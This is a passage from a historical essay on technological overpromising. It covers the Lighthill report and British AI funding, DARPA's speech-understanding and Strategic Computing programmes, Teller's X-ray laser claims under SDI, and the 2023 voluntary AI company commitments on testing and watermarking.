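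None of the replies showed that the famous forecasts had come true. Sutherland called the wilder forecasts irrelevant to the quality of the research, but even he thought much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and he advised against spending £1 million on it at once. Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill. So did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who himself worked at Edinburgh, although he wanted more attention to the mind's "software" and sympathised with Sutherland's defence of basic research. The council could therefore find experts who shared some of its doubts.

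Martin Lam, a former civil servant, checked Lighthill's judgements against what had happened since. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), the article to which Michie was replying, he found more of them right than wrong.

| Subject | Lighthill in 1972 | Lam in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text | Good progress, though surprisingly hard | Right: products were on sale |
| Handwriting | Out of reach | Mainly right, except for checking signatures |
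| Ordinary speech | Success only with very small vocabularies | Still right for products on the market |
| Machine translation | The most notorious disappointment | Too gloomy: several systems were in use |
| AI as a single field | Would split apart | Less right: researchers shared methods |

Computers now routinely do all four tasks in the table. Lighthill's most general forecast was that nobody would build, before 2000, a broad system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. He refused to guess about later years.

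### Edinburgh and the council

Lighthill removed his comments on particular British projects from the published version, so readers can't tell from it what he told the council about Edinburgh. Using Lighthill's and Michie's private papers, Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that the council had given Lighthill early guidance on the direction of a report that was supposed to be independent. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, suggests the council did this because it was worried about the lack of promised results and the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex were both pressing for.

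Agar also traces the verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Before publishing the 1952 paper that founded the study of sound made by moving air, Lighthill spent sixteen months rewriting it so that aircraft-engine designers could understand it. In a televised debate at the Royal Institution in 1973, McCarthy argued that scientists had studied turbulence, part of Lighthill's own subject, for a century without fully understanding it. According to McCarthy's *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, and the BBC cut the exchange. If McCarthy remembered this correctly, Lighthill seems to have judged his own subject by the same standard as AI.

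The principle explains why Lighthill favoured continued work in A and C even though he found disappointed hopes in all three categories. If failed forecasts alone had decided what to cut, speech recognition should have been among the first areas to go. Promises did count against category B, though, because he added that predictions about robots were the wildest and that people were still making them.

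Edinburgh had troubles unrelated to forecasts. Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory had joined Michie there in 1967. Gregory, who had been running the department's routine business, left in 1970. Bushell describes the friction that followed over who should do the administration and who could use the computers. It became bad enough that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department. The historian James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, found that the AI groups' publicity and light teaching duties had also made them enemies in other departments. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped the university put its AI work in order "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

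Haigh goes further, stating that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. He relies on Agar, whose summary claims only that there was a steer. Michie's account broadly agrees with Haigh's, although Michie was the injured party. The council's computing committee reviewed the subject in 1972 and picked out machine intelligence for more support. Flowers asked for Lighthill's report on a personal basis after seeing a draft of that review. Edinburgh's robot project, FREDDY, ended in February 1973, two months before the council published Lighthill's criticisms.

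The committee that wanted to spend more had lived through the same decade of failed predictions as Flowers and Lighthill, so the predictions alone can't have turned the council against AI. They mattered because they gave Lighthill an argument that people outside the field could follow. The choice of Lighthill and the situation at Edinburgh had more influence on where the cuts fell.

Lam explains the spread of the damage by analogy with a government research board and a jury he served on during the same period. In both groups, members who were unsure what to think tended to gather round whoever first stated a strong opinion. He thought the scientific establishment gathered round Lighthill's report in the same way, especially the great majority who had never read it. They knew only that it was unfavourable to AI, so they became suspicious of even the kinds of work Lighthill had recommended.

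### Was there an "AI winter" in the 1970s?

Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff by 1979, and Michie recalled that many of the most gifted researchers left Britain. It is hard to say how much the field would have achieved without these losses. Sparck Jones pointed out in *Re Lam* that AI had always been tiny. By her count, biology at Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students as AI, so the field's small size was a simpler explanation for its slow progress than foolish ambitions.

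Haigh disputes popular accounts that generalize from Britain to the whole world and describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", a period when funding for AI and belief in it dwindled. The evidence includes membership figures for SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500, or one in eleven of the association's members. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, and that nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international conference in 1977.

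These figures are good evidence that interest in AI grew. They are much weaker evidence about funding, because anyone could join the group without a grant, and a laboratory's students could keep joining after it lost its biggest contract. They can't show whether officials still trusted AI researchers. The word counts don't measure approval, because books that attacked AI also used its name. The membership figures come from an American society, so the collapse of a few British groups would hardly change them.

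Haigh accepts that a few elite American laboratories may have suffered, but finds it unclear whether Lighthill had anything to do with it, since Congress restricted military research funding in the same year. McCarthy, whose laboratory depended on military funding, thought Lighthill's report had probably done little harm except to Britain's ability to compete. Haigh uses the term "AI winter" only for the slump of the late 1980s.

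### The money returns

British funders returned to AI within a decade, again on researchers' advice. In September 1982 the renamed Science and Engineering Research Council held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that reason from a store of expert knowledge. In October, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported on British AI and, as Agar records, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had supported Lighthill in 1973, so one of the council's earlier advisers was now giving it different advice.

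The research council accepted the findings of the September meeting, and they became part of the Alvey Programme, a government scheme that paid companies and universities to work together on information technology. Policy@Manchester's *To Every Thing There Is a Season* (2018), by one of the programme's evaluators, puts its size at £350 million, or about £940 million at 2018 prices, though AI was only one part of it. Lam attributes the revival in funding mainly to competition from the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese programme of the early 1980s to build computers that could reason. The project also made large promises, and by the end of 1988 it was clear that it would miss many of its goals or reach them late.

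Michie believed that Alvey's officials chose the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" because Lighthill had discredited "artificial intelligence". He wrote that the new label suited logic programming and expert systems but left little room for machine learning, the approach behind most of today's AI. The official reviewer estimated that this part of Alvey added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research. Lam noted that the programme had so far produced more researchers than finished products.

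## The US defence research agency's AI programmes, 1971–1993

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. In its Speech Understanding Research programme of 1971 to 1976, researchers set written performance targets for their machines, and one machine met them, but the agency ended the funding anyway. For the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, the agency described robot scouts and reasoning machines to Congress, received about $1 billion over ten years, and produced only part of what it had described.

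### The speech targets

In 1971 Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University chaired a study group that set targets for machine understanding of speech. Within five years, a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary was to understand many speakers talking without pauses between words. It had to get the meaning right more than 90% of the time. The targets allowed for cooperative speakers, a quiet room, and sentences that followed an artificial grammar on a single subject.

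Carnegie Mellon built Harpy, the best of the resulting systems, which took spoken questions about a collection of research papers, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" It worked in four steps:

1. Before anyone spoke, a program combined the grammar, the vocabulary and the likely pronunciations of each word into one network of about 15,000 points. Every path through the network spelled out a permitted sentence, sound by sound.
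2. When someone spoke, Harpy cut the recording into short segments and compared each one with stored samples of about 100 speech sounds.
3. It moved through the network one segment at a time, scored each path by how well its sounds matched the recording, and dropped every path that scored much worse than the current best.
4. At the end of the sentence, it took the best-scoring path and read off the words.

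The third step, now known as beam search, is a heuristic that deals with Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. About 33 words could come next at a typical point, so a five-word sentence could take some 39 million forms, and Harpy kept only a small number of them under consideration. If a slurred word briefly gave the right path a bad score, Harpy could discard that path permanently.

| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
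|---|---|
| Many speakers | Five, three men and two women |
| 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Under 10% errors of meaning | 5% |
| About 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | 28 million |
| Working within five years | Working in 1976 |

The speech researchers wanted to continue, but the agency declined to fund another five years. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that the agency commissioned and then stopped paying for, Roland and Shiman write that George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, drastically cut speech research when it missed its benchmarks. That can't be true of Harpy, which met every target. It is closer to the truth for the programme as a whole, because each of the other three systems in the final tests missed at least one.

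Harpy also relied on allowances in the targets. A computer running a million instructions a second would have needed 28 seconds to process one second of speech, and Harpy relied on an artificial grammar that no ship's crew uses. Harpy did what the researchers had said in 1971 that a machine would do, but by 1976 the agency probably wanted to know how the Navy could use it.

### The requirement of military need

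In the 1960s ARPA funded a few favoured laboratories without competitive review or a list of expected results. The Vietnam War made Congress less willing to let the military fund whatever it found interesting. Roland and Shiman trace the change to Senator Mike Mansfield, who added a rule to the 1970 defence appropriation act barring the department from doing basic research. They say Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the department kept the habits it had formed to comply. Haigh instead dates the ban on research without a direct military purpose to 1973. On either account, the new attitude was in place well before Harpy's test. In 1972 Congress also added "Defense" to the agency's name, making it DARPA.

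The Mansfield Amendment changed what researchers and their funders claimed. Larry Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office at the time, recalled that in its submissions to Congress about AI "the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". Mansfield had wanted to restrain the military, but his amendment also rewarded anyone who could forecast a military use for ideas still in the laboratory.

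Heilmeier asked six questions about each proposal, including how to measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. By his own account, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to give money to good people and not ask questions. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Under him, basic research lost its majority share of the computing office's budget, falling from about 60% in the early 1970s to 42% by 1980. Some AI projects would have suffered under any director, because the agency's total inflation-adjusted funding fell steadily between 1970 and 1976.

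The speech researchers were among the few in AI who already had answers to Heilmeier's questions. His impatience with the rest of the field may have helped to end their funding, but the surviving evidence doesn't show how much it influenced him compared with other considerations.

### Selling Strategic Computing

In 1982 Robert Kahn, who now headed the computing office, proposed to spend about $700 million over six years on microchips, faster computers and AI. He was confident that useful things would follow but wouldn't say what or when. He often argued that nobody could have asked the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had sounded out members of Congress and their aides, who told him that a request of that size needed a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper wanted military products with set dates.

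While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to the agency, rewrite the plan. Kahn found the new version "inflammatory" and agreed to add timelines only if the document named no author. For the timelines, he asked experts to forecast progress in their own fields and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. Most of them worked at laboratories that DARPA already funded. Newell later said of IPTO, the agency's computing office, "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves".

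DARPA's finished plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated the cost at about $600 million for the first five years. It raised the possibility of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for scouting and attack, and chose three applications to develop first: an autonomous vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle was to drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. The planners estimated that its vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Computers at the time managed 30 to 40 million, so the planners were counting on machines at least 250 times faster that would also fit inside the vehicle.

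The plan contained many numbers, and some of its claims were as easy to test as the speech targets, but it was vague about what would count as success for the programme as a whole. Roland and Shiman found that legislators saw the programme as an answer to Japan, critics saw it as a route to killer robots, and researchers saw it as support for their laboratories. At a conference in 1985, one participant said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money".

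Fear of Japanese competition did most to persuade Congress to fund the programme. Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take over AI. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and recommended DARPA as one body that could respond. DARPA had long funded his research, and he had co-founded three companies in the field, so he and his colleagues stood to gain from the spending he recommended. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little". A leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee nevertheless told Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

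Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong track. Cooper later admitted that he had nonetheless used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with legislators. This was worse than an optimistic forecast, because he was telling policymakers something he didn't believe.

Congress approved the programme's funding in December 1983. A year later, with work well under way, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, endorsed the planned applications. Two members dissented, including Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of the software for IBM's System/360 computers. He wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". His warning was sound, but Congress had already approved the money.

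### Expert systems and their upkeep

DARPA made expert systems central to the plan and called recent progress in them perhaps the most "stunning" of all. To build one, an engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down her reasoning as if-then rules, ran the rules on test cases and corrected them where they failed. A program called an inference engine then looked for a rule whose "if" part matched the known facts, added the "then" part to those facts, and repeated this until it had an answer.

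Three invented rules for a robot vehicle show how this works:

1. If an object has a trunk and branches, it is a tree.
2. If an object is a tree, it is an obstacle.
3. If an obstacle lies on the route, steer around it.

If an object ahead has a trunk and branches, the engine applies the rules in order and steers around it. It can also print the chain of rules as an explanation, which was one of the method's attractions. But it will steer around even a sapling that the vehicle could flatten. An engineer can add a fourth rule, that a tree thinner than five centimetres is not an obstacle, but must then decide whether it overrides the second. In a system with thousands of rules, any new rule can conflict with existing ones in this way. DARPA's planners expected the vehicle to need about 6,500 rules, when existing systems had around 2,000.

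The best-known commercial system, XCON, chose the parts for each customer's order at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Even at $200,000 a year each, generous for the time, they would have cost about $12 million, so DEC probably still saved money.

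Most other customers didn't have DEC's volume of orders or its engineers. They had bought software to replace scarce experts, then had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it, at wages the boom had driven up. Few could afford this for long, and the expert-systems industry soon collapsed. The programs often worked as promised in the first year, but their makers had said too little about later years.

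### The vehicle

Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project at DARPA, asked vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He thought their answers were too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and he settled on a compromise that they still thought was too hard. In this case an official inflated the claim despite objections from the people who understood the technology.

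The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the vehicle in August 1984. DARPA then added an early demonstration for May 1985, which Roland and Shiman suggest may have been timed for budget hearings. The vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about three metres high, drove 1,016 metres along a paved road near Denver in just under 18 minutes, slower than a person walks. It steered by sight for 870 metres and estimated its path for the rest, which the test rules allowed. In summer 1987 it crossed open country on its own for the first time, steering around gullies and bushes. That November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour, four more than the milestone required, and drove around plastic rubbish bins in the road.

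The vehicle was meeting its yearly milestones but remained far from the planned speed of 60 kilometres an hour. Low sun, shadows and dirt on the tarmac confused its camera. The engineers found that flat roads, hills and curves each needed a different program. On Carnegie Mellon's smaller test vehicle, the camera sometimes took tree trunks for roads, and no rule about trees could correct the mistake. Because another demonstration was always approaching, Martin Marietta chose safe techniques that would pass it and had little time to try the researchers' new ones. Cooper had expected the vehicle to advance research, but Roland and Shiman conclude that it held research back.

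The day after the successful run of November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the work "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled the vehicle the following April, after spending more than $13 million.

Meeting its targets had therefore helped the vehicle no more than it had helped Harpy. In both cases the agency lacked a military customer who wanted the result. One army officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which made it an easy target. The army did have some interest in the technology, since Leighty and Lane describe a partnership on robotic vehicles between DARPA and the army's tank command. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) later credited the vehicle with the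 next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving after the laboratory robots of earlier decades.

### The predicted winter

In 1984, when AI was still well funded, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He described a "deep unease" among researchers that excessive hopes would end in disaster. He also sketched a worst case for five years ahead, though he thought it unlikely. In it, Strategic Computing "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Japanese project goes nowhere, the start-ups fail, and researchers rename their projects to escape the backlash. He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

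Haigh rejects the idea of an AI winter in the 1970s but thinks the later one happened as described. He is largely right about the companies selling expert systems, but DARPA's cuts began for a reason that had little to do with AI. In December 1985 Congress passed a law that forced automatic cuts in government spending, and the Strategic Computing programme received about $104 million for 1986 instead of the $142 million the administration had requested. Earlier in 1985, several senators had defeated an attempt to cut the programme. One of them, Jeff Bingaman, complained in 1986 that DARPA's own managers were holding back its money, and by then the programme had stronger support in Congress than in DARPA's head office.

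Another researcher, the New York University mathematician Jacob Schwartz, took over the computing office in 1987 and cut the budget for AI and robotics from $47 million that year to under $31 million in 1989. He believed that AI was possible but that its basic ideas were not ready, and he compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He cut expert systems heavily but gave more money to speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests of progress. By then a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95% accuracy. Measured results protected this speech programme, although they had not saved its predecessor in 1976.

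Schwartz favoured parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors. Roland and Shiman describe how DARPA moved Strategic Computing's work on these machines into a larger government programme for high-performance computing, aimed at scientific calculation instead of machine intelligence. The agency stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988. In 1990 its director, Craig Fields, did not mention the programme by name in his budget testimony, and by 1993 it had disappeared from the budget.

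Congress had been pressing DARPA for results since about 1988, but the agency never formally explained to legislators what had become of the 1983 plan. Legislators therefore had no occasion to compare the promises with the results, and Congress went on to give the new computing programme far more money than Strategic Computing had ever received. If legislators lost trust in computer scientists generally, the budget did not reflect it. AI researchers lost money and standing, while colleagues in neighbouring fields, some in the same universities, gained both.

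DARPA also returned to unmanned vehicles soon after the cancellation. The Gulf War of 1991 revived military interest in them, and the agency started new projects, this time with the army's full backing. Carnegie Mellon, which had kept its own test vehicles running, put its system into an army truck that reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. The system steered with neural networks, which the planners of Strategic Computing had discounted.

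## The X-ray laser and the president's advisers, 1983–1992

In March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists for a defence that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. One weapon proposed for it was an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb. Its chief promoter was Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb. Teller had helped to found the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which was developing the laser, and he also sat on the White House Science Council, so he could praise his own laboratory's work directly to the president's senior officials. Roy Woodruff, who ran nuclear weapons design at Livermore, thought Teller's letters to them were misleading. He wrote corrections, but the laboratory's director didn't want him to send them.

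### Fifty rods around a bomb

In any laser, light passing an energised atom can make it give off more light of the same wavelength in the same direction. Most lasers use mirrors to send the light through the material many times. No suitable mirrors existed for X-rays, so the light had to build up in one pass along a thin rod, which took an enormous burst of energy. As Hecht, in *The History of the X-ray Laser*, describes the weapon, it would have worked like this:

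1. A bomb in space carries about 50 rods, each one to two and a half metres long, and each rod points at a different missile.
2. The bomb explodes, and its X-rays energise the atoms in the rods.
3. The atoms give off X-rays of their own. Those travelling along a rod set off more on the way, so a strong beam leaves the end.
4. The beam reaches a missile hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The explosion destroys the weapon.

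The figures for the number and length of the rods come from a 1981 leak to the magazine Aviation Week. If the weapon worked, one bomb could disable dozens of warheads. Hecht compares the rods to uncooked spaghetti and asks how anyone could aim 50 of them at 50 moving targets while the explosives that set off the bomb were shaking the rods. The atmosphere would stop the beam below about 80 kilometres, so the Soviet Union could protect its missiles by giving them engines that burned out sooner.

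The laser's usefulness as a weapon depended on its *brightness*, the power a beam delivers within a given angle. A beam that spreads by one part in 100,000 is 20 metres wide after 2,000 kilometres. A beam with the same energy that spreads by only one part in a million is 2 metres wide at that distance, and puts 100 times as much energy on each square metre of the missile. A rod could therefore produce laser light and still not be bright enough to work as a weapon.

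### What the tests showed

Livermore tested the X-ray laser underground in Nevada in 1978, but the sensors failed. Two designs worked in November 1980. The sensors failed again in March 1983, three days after Reagan's speech, and a test called Romano succeeded on 16 December 1983.

Doubts about the brightness readings became public in 1985. The instruments measured the beam's brightness by the glow of reflectors in its path, but heat from the bomb could also make the reflectors glow. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'*, scientists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, thought this might invalidate the tests, and an internal review at Livermore reached the same conclusion. Thirty members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test, called Goldstone, until Livermore had solved the problem, but the Pentagon refused.

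The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated the dispute and reported in *SDI Program* (1986) that there was no "design flaw" as such, though secrecy prevented it from explaining why. It agreed that Livermore's figures for absolute power had been inaccurate. The scientists whom the press had named as critics turned out to be reviewers or participants who generally supported the programme, and none doubted that the laser had worked. Livermore had briefed the SDI office on its results in June 1985 and presented corrected figures in July. GAO also saw no need to have delayed the Goldstone test, which took place on 28 December 1985 and showed a dimmer beam than Livermore had believed it was getting. Attempts to focus the beam also failed.

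The government was still trying to speed up the work. For 1986 the SDI office gave Livermore $20 million for the X-ray laser in addition to a classified budget, and the Pentagon proposed transferring another $62 million to the weapons laboratories, mostly for the same work. Officials told GAO that they needed to learn quickly what the Soviet Union could build. Disappointing tests hardly weakened this argument, because a beam too weak to stop missiles might still destroy American satellites.

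### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

On 22 December 1983, six days after the Romano test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction, but Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it. Batzel later explained that Keyworth was a physicist who had been briefed on the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

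On 28 December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, a senior arms-control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. By then he was promoting a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. Livermore had begun experiments on some components but had never tested the design in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze, and again Batzel preferred that he not send it. Batzel objected that Woodruff was discussing budgets with Nitze outside the normal process, and that Teller's claims broke no law of physics and came with many qualifications. But Nitze and McFarlane were not physicists and could not be expected to discount Teller's claims as Keyworth might.

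GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compares Teller's statements with Woodruff's drafts and with what Livermore's managers were telling the government.

| Teller's claim | Woodruff's unsent correction | The laboratory's official statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1983: three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | "Solid qualitative agreement" | Two in "excellent quantitative agreement", one in "solid qualitative agreement" |
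| 1983: ready for engineering | Not ready, because key experiments remained | More data needed before anyone could judge a weapon |
| 1984: the original design, Excalibur, would reach its target brightness in the foreseeable future | Not this century on current funding, but possible with about $150 million a year | Similar dates, assuming money that never came |
| 1984: one Super-Excalibur device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down all Soviet land-based missiles launched within its view | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | GAO did not search for comparable statements |

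Woodruff himself made the official statement about the three measurements. He sent it to Keyworth and other officials in January 1984, about two weeks after drafting the letter that described the results more cautiously. In February 1985 he included Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in a presentation to senators, but gave no date for it. Teller's defenders could fairly say that Woodruff, his critic, had used some of the same language.

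Much less could be said in defense of Super-Excalibur, the desk-sized weapon. In February 1986 Batzel told a House committee that no data supported it. He later added that no data refuted it either, though nobody had tried to build it. Teller had at least told McFarlane that it would need "considerable luck". GAO replaced Teller's dates with vague phrases because the dates were secret, so outsiders still can't tell whether he missed any deadline he set.

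Woodruff argued his case in person to Keyworth in February 1984 and to Nitze, for about two hours, a year later, but he left Nitze nothing in writing and never discussed the laser with McFarlane. In April 1985 Teller's protégé, Lowell Wood, briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. Woodruff couldn't get a meeting with Casey.

Woodruff asked to leave his post on 29 October 1985. He explained why in an April 1987 grievance letter to the president of the University of California, which ran the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times article *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quotes his complaint that by staying he would have lent his credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. He wrote that Batzel had refused to let him send corrections, while GAO's account uses the weaker word "preferred". The university's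 inquiry attributed the dispute to "a valid difference of opinion".

### How much the White House believed

Keyworth owed his job partly to Teller's recommendation, but he didn't just take Teller's word. On 11 June 1985, hours before Teller was due to see Reagan, Keyworth warned the White House chief of staff about "rather startling claims" that Wood had made for the laser (Keyworth, 1985, *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*). He wrote that its feasibility was uncertain and that the government had deliberately kept it out of SDI's limelight, partly because it was nuclear. He also thought it would be destabilising because it would suit a country planning to strike first. He expected Teller to ask for $50–80 million.

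Keyworth was less sceptical about other Livermore projects. Although he had warned the White House about one overpromise, he made another when he told the chief of staff in the same memorandum that two other lasers could allow a demonstration of SDI's feasibility by 1988–89. One was the free-electron laser, which produces light by sending fast electrons through magnets. In 1987 a panel of physicists estimated that it needed between 100,000 and a million times more peak power than researchers had shown at the relevant wavelength.

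Teller's meeting with Reagan lasted about a quarter of an hour, and no one has found minutes of it. Reagan wrote in his diary that Teller had reported on research into stopping nuclear missiles and that Congress was cutting the funds. Reagan didn't mention the X-ray laser in the entry.

It is also uncertain how much the laser influenced Reagan's decision to launch SDI. Teller had met Reagan in September 1982, and the journalist Robert Scheer maintained that Teller's account of the laser was the basis of Reagan's hope for a missile shield. Scheer was replying in *The Whistle Blower* to a letter from Hall, a retired Air Force colonel, who recalled that an Air Force panel had discussed missile defence with non-nuclear lasers in the late 1960s. That earlier discussion doesn't show what persuaded Reagan, but Scheer's case rests on inference. Hecht adds that Reagan supported the research but resisted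 putting new nuclear weapons in space because he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

### The auditors' verdict

Woodruff's letter reached the newspapers in October 1987, and Representative George Brown asked GAO to investigate. The auditors compared Teller's and Wood's statements to officials with those of Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, and found that the managers had made statements similar to most of the ones Woodruff objected to. They also found no general agreement among Livermore scientists on whether Teller's and Wood's statements were accurate. Most of those who gave an opinion on Super-Excalibur thought that reaching its brightness goal within a few years was conceivable, or at least not impossible.

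These findings favour Teller, but GAO used the managers' statements as its standard without checking them, and it did not decide whether either side was right. If the laboratory as a whole was too optimistic, Teller's statements could have matched its official position and still been badly wrong. GAO also relied mostly on documents, so it could learn little about what anyone had told officials in person.

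The Department of Energy had already commissioned two inquiries, by George Dacey, president of another weapons laboratory, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. Keyworth, Nitze, McFarlane and others told Foster that they had not been misled, and that the presentations were like those of other experts promoting "visionary" technologies. Keyworth's memorandum supports his account. The only evidence for the others' accounts is their own word, and officials rarely like to admit being fooled.

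Representative Pete Stark called GAO's report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased", but GAO refused to retract it, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

### The physicists' study

In November 1983, the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, decided to conduct its own study of lasers and particle beams as weapons. Physics Today reported that Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, endorsed the idea of an independent study by such a body. The study group published its findings in April 1987.

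The summary by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* accepted that a bomb-powered X-ray laser "has been demonstrated", but that nobody had proved a militarily useful one could be made. This wording closely follows a statement that George Miller, Woodruff's successor as weapons chief at Livermore, made to the journal *Science* in 1985. A subcommittee had reviewed progress on X-ray lasers, but the study's terms excluded any evaluation of the bomb as a power source, which was secret. The outside experts therefore added little about this weapon to what Miller had already admitted.

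Bloembergen and colleagues' broader conclusion was more damaging. Even in the best circumstances, they expected it to take a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about beam weapons for missile defence. They also warned that a working X-ray laser would be a special threat to the satellites that such a defence would depend on.

Supporters of SDI attacked the study, and politicians on both sides had scientists they were willing to believe. Wood and Gregory Canavan, a Los Alamos physicist, alleged that the study contained errors of up to a factor of 100. Representative Henry Hyde sent his colleagues an article based on Canavan's work. According to the article, the study's estimate of satellite power needs was 30 times too high. Physics Today found that the study's estimate and Canavan's differed by a factor of about two.

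### Who lost trust

By the time the study came out, the SDI office had shifted its near-term plans towards weapons that destroy missiles by hitting them. The 1988 budget ended development of the X-ray laser as a weapon. Underground tests of bomb-powered lasers continued until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Most of the data remain secret. Scientists now study proteins and other materials with X-ray lasers that need no bomb.

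Teller kept his access to the White House. In 1988 he and Wood briefed Reagan on Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small rockets that would collide with missiles, and it became central to the government's plans for missile defence. Officials who already regarded Teller as an optimist had little reason to think less of him when the laser disappointed. He was, in Pielke's terms, an open issue advocate, so they discounted his advice.

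Livermore seems to have suffered more. John Harvey, who directed the laboratory's work on advanced strategic systems, recalled people in Washington asking him what the next lie would be. Brown said the affair had raised questions about the laboratory's objectivity and reliability. Batzel's decision may have contributed to this, because Livermore could have shown its critics written corrections sent at the time. The laboratory later planned a written policy to separate scientists' personal opinions from its official views.

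There is little sign that officials lost faith in scientific advice generally. The members of Congress who distrusted Livermore's measurements relied on Los Alamos and on Livermore's own reviewers, and Hyde relied on one Los Alamos physicist against a panel of others. After GAO reported, however, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. That warning would have worried a later scientist in Woodruff's position.

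## AI companies' voluntary commitments and watermarking, 2023–2026

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made promises to the White House about their own conduct, such as testing their models before release and publishing the results, whereas the developers in the four earlier cases had made promises about machines. A company can keep most promises about its conduct without inventing anything. Labelling AI-generated content was a partial exception because it depended on watermarks, which are hidden marks that a detector can find, and researchers were still working out the limits of watermarks.

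### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

1. Test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both staff and outside experts.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
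4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, through "robust provenance, watermarking, or both".
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of significant new models.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

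Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

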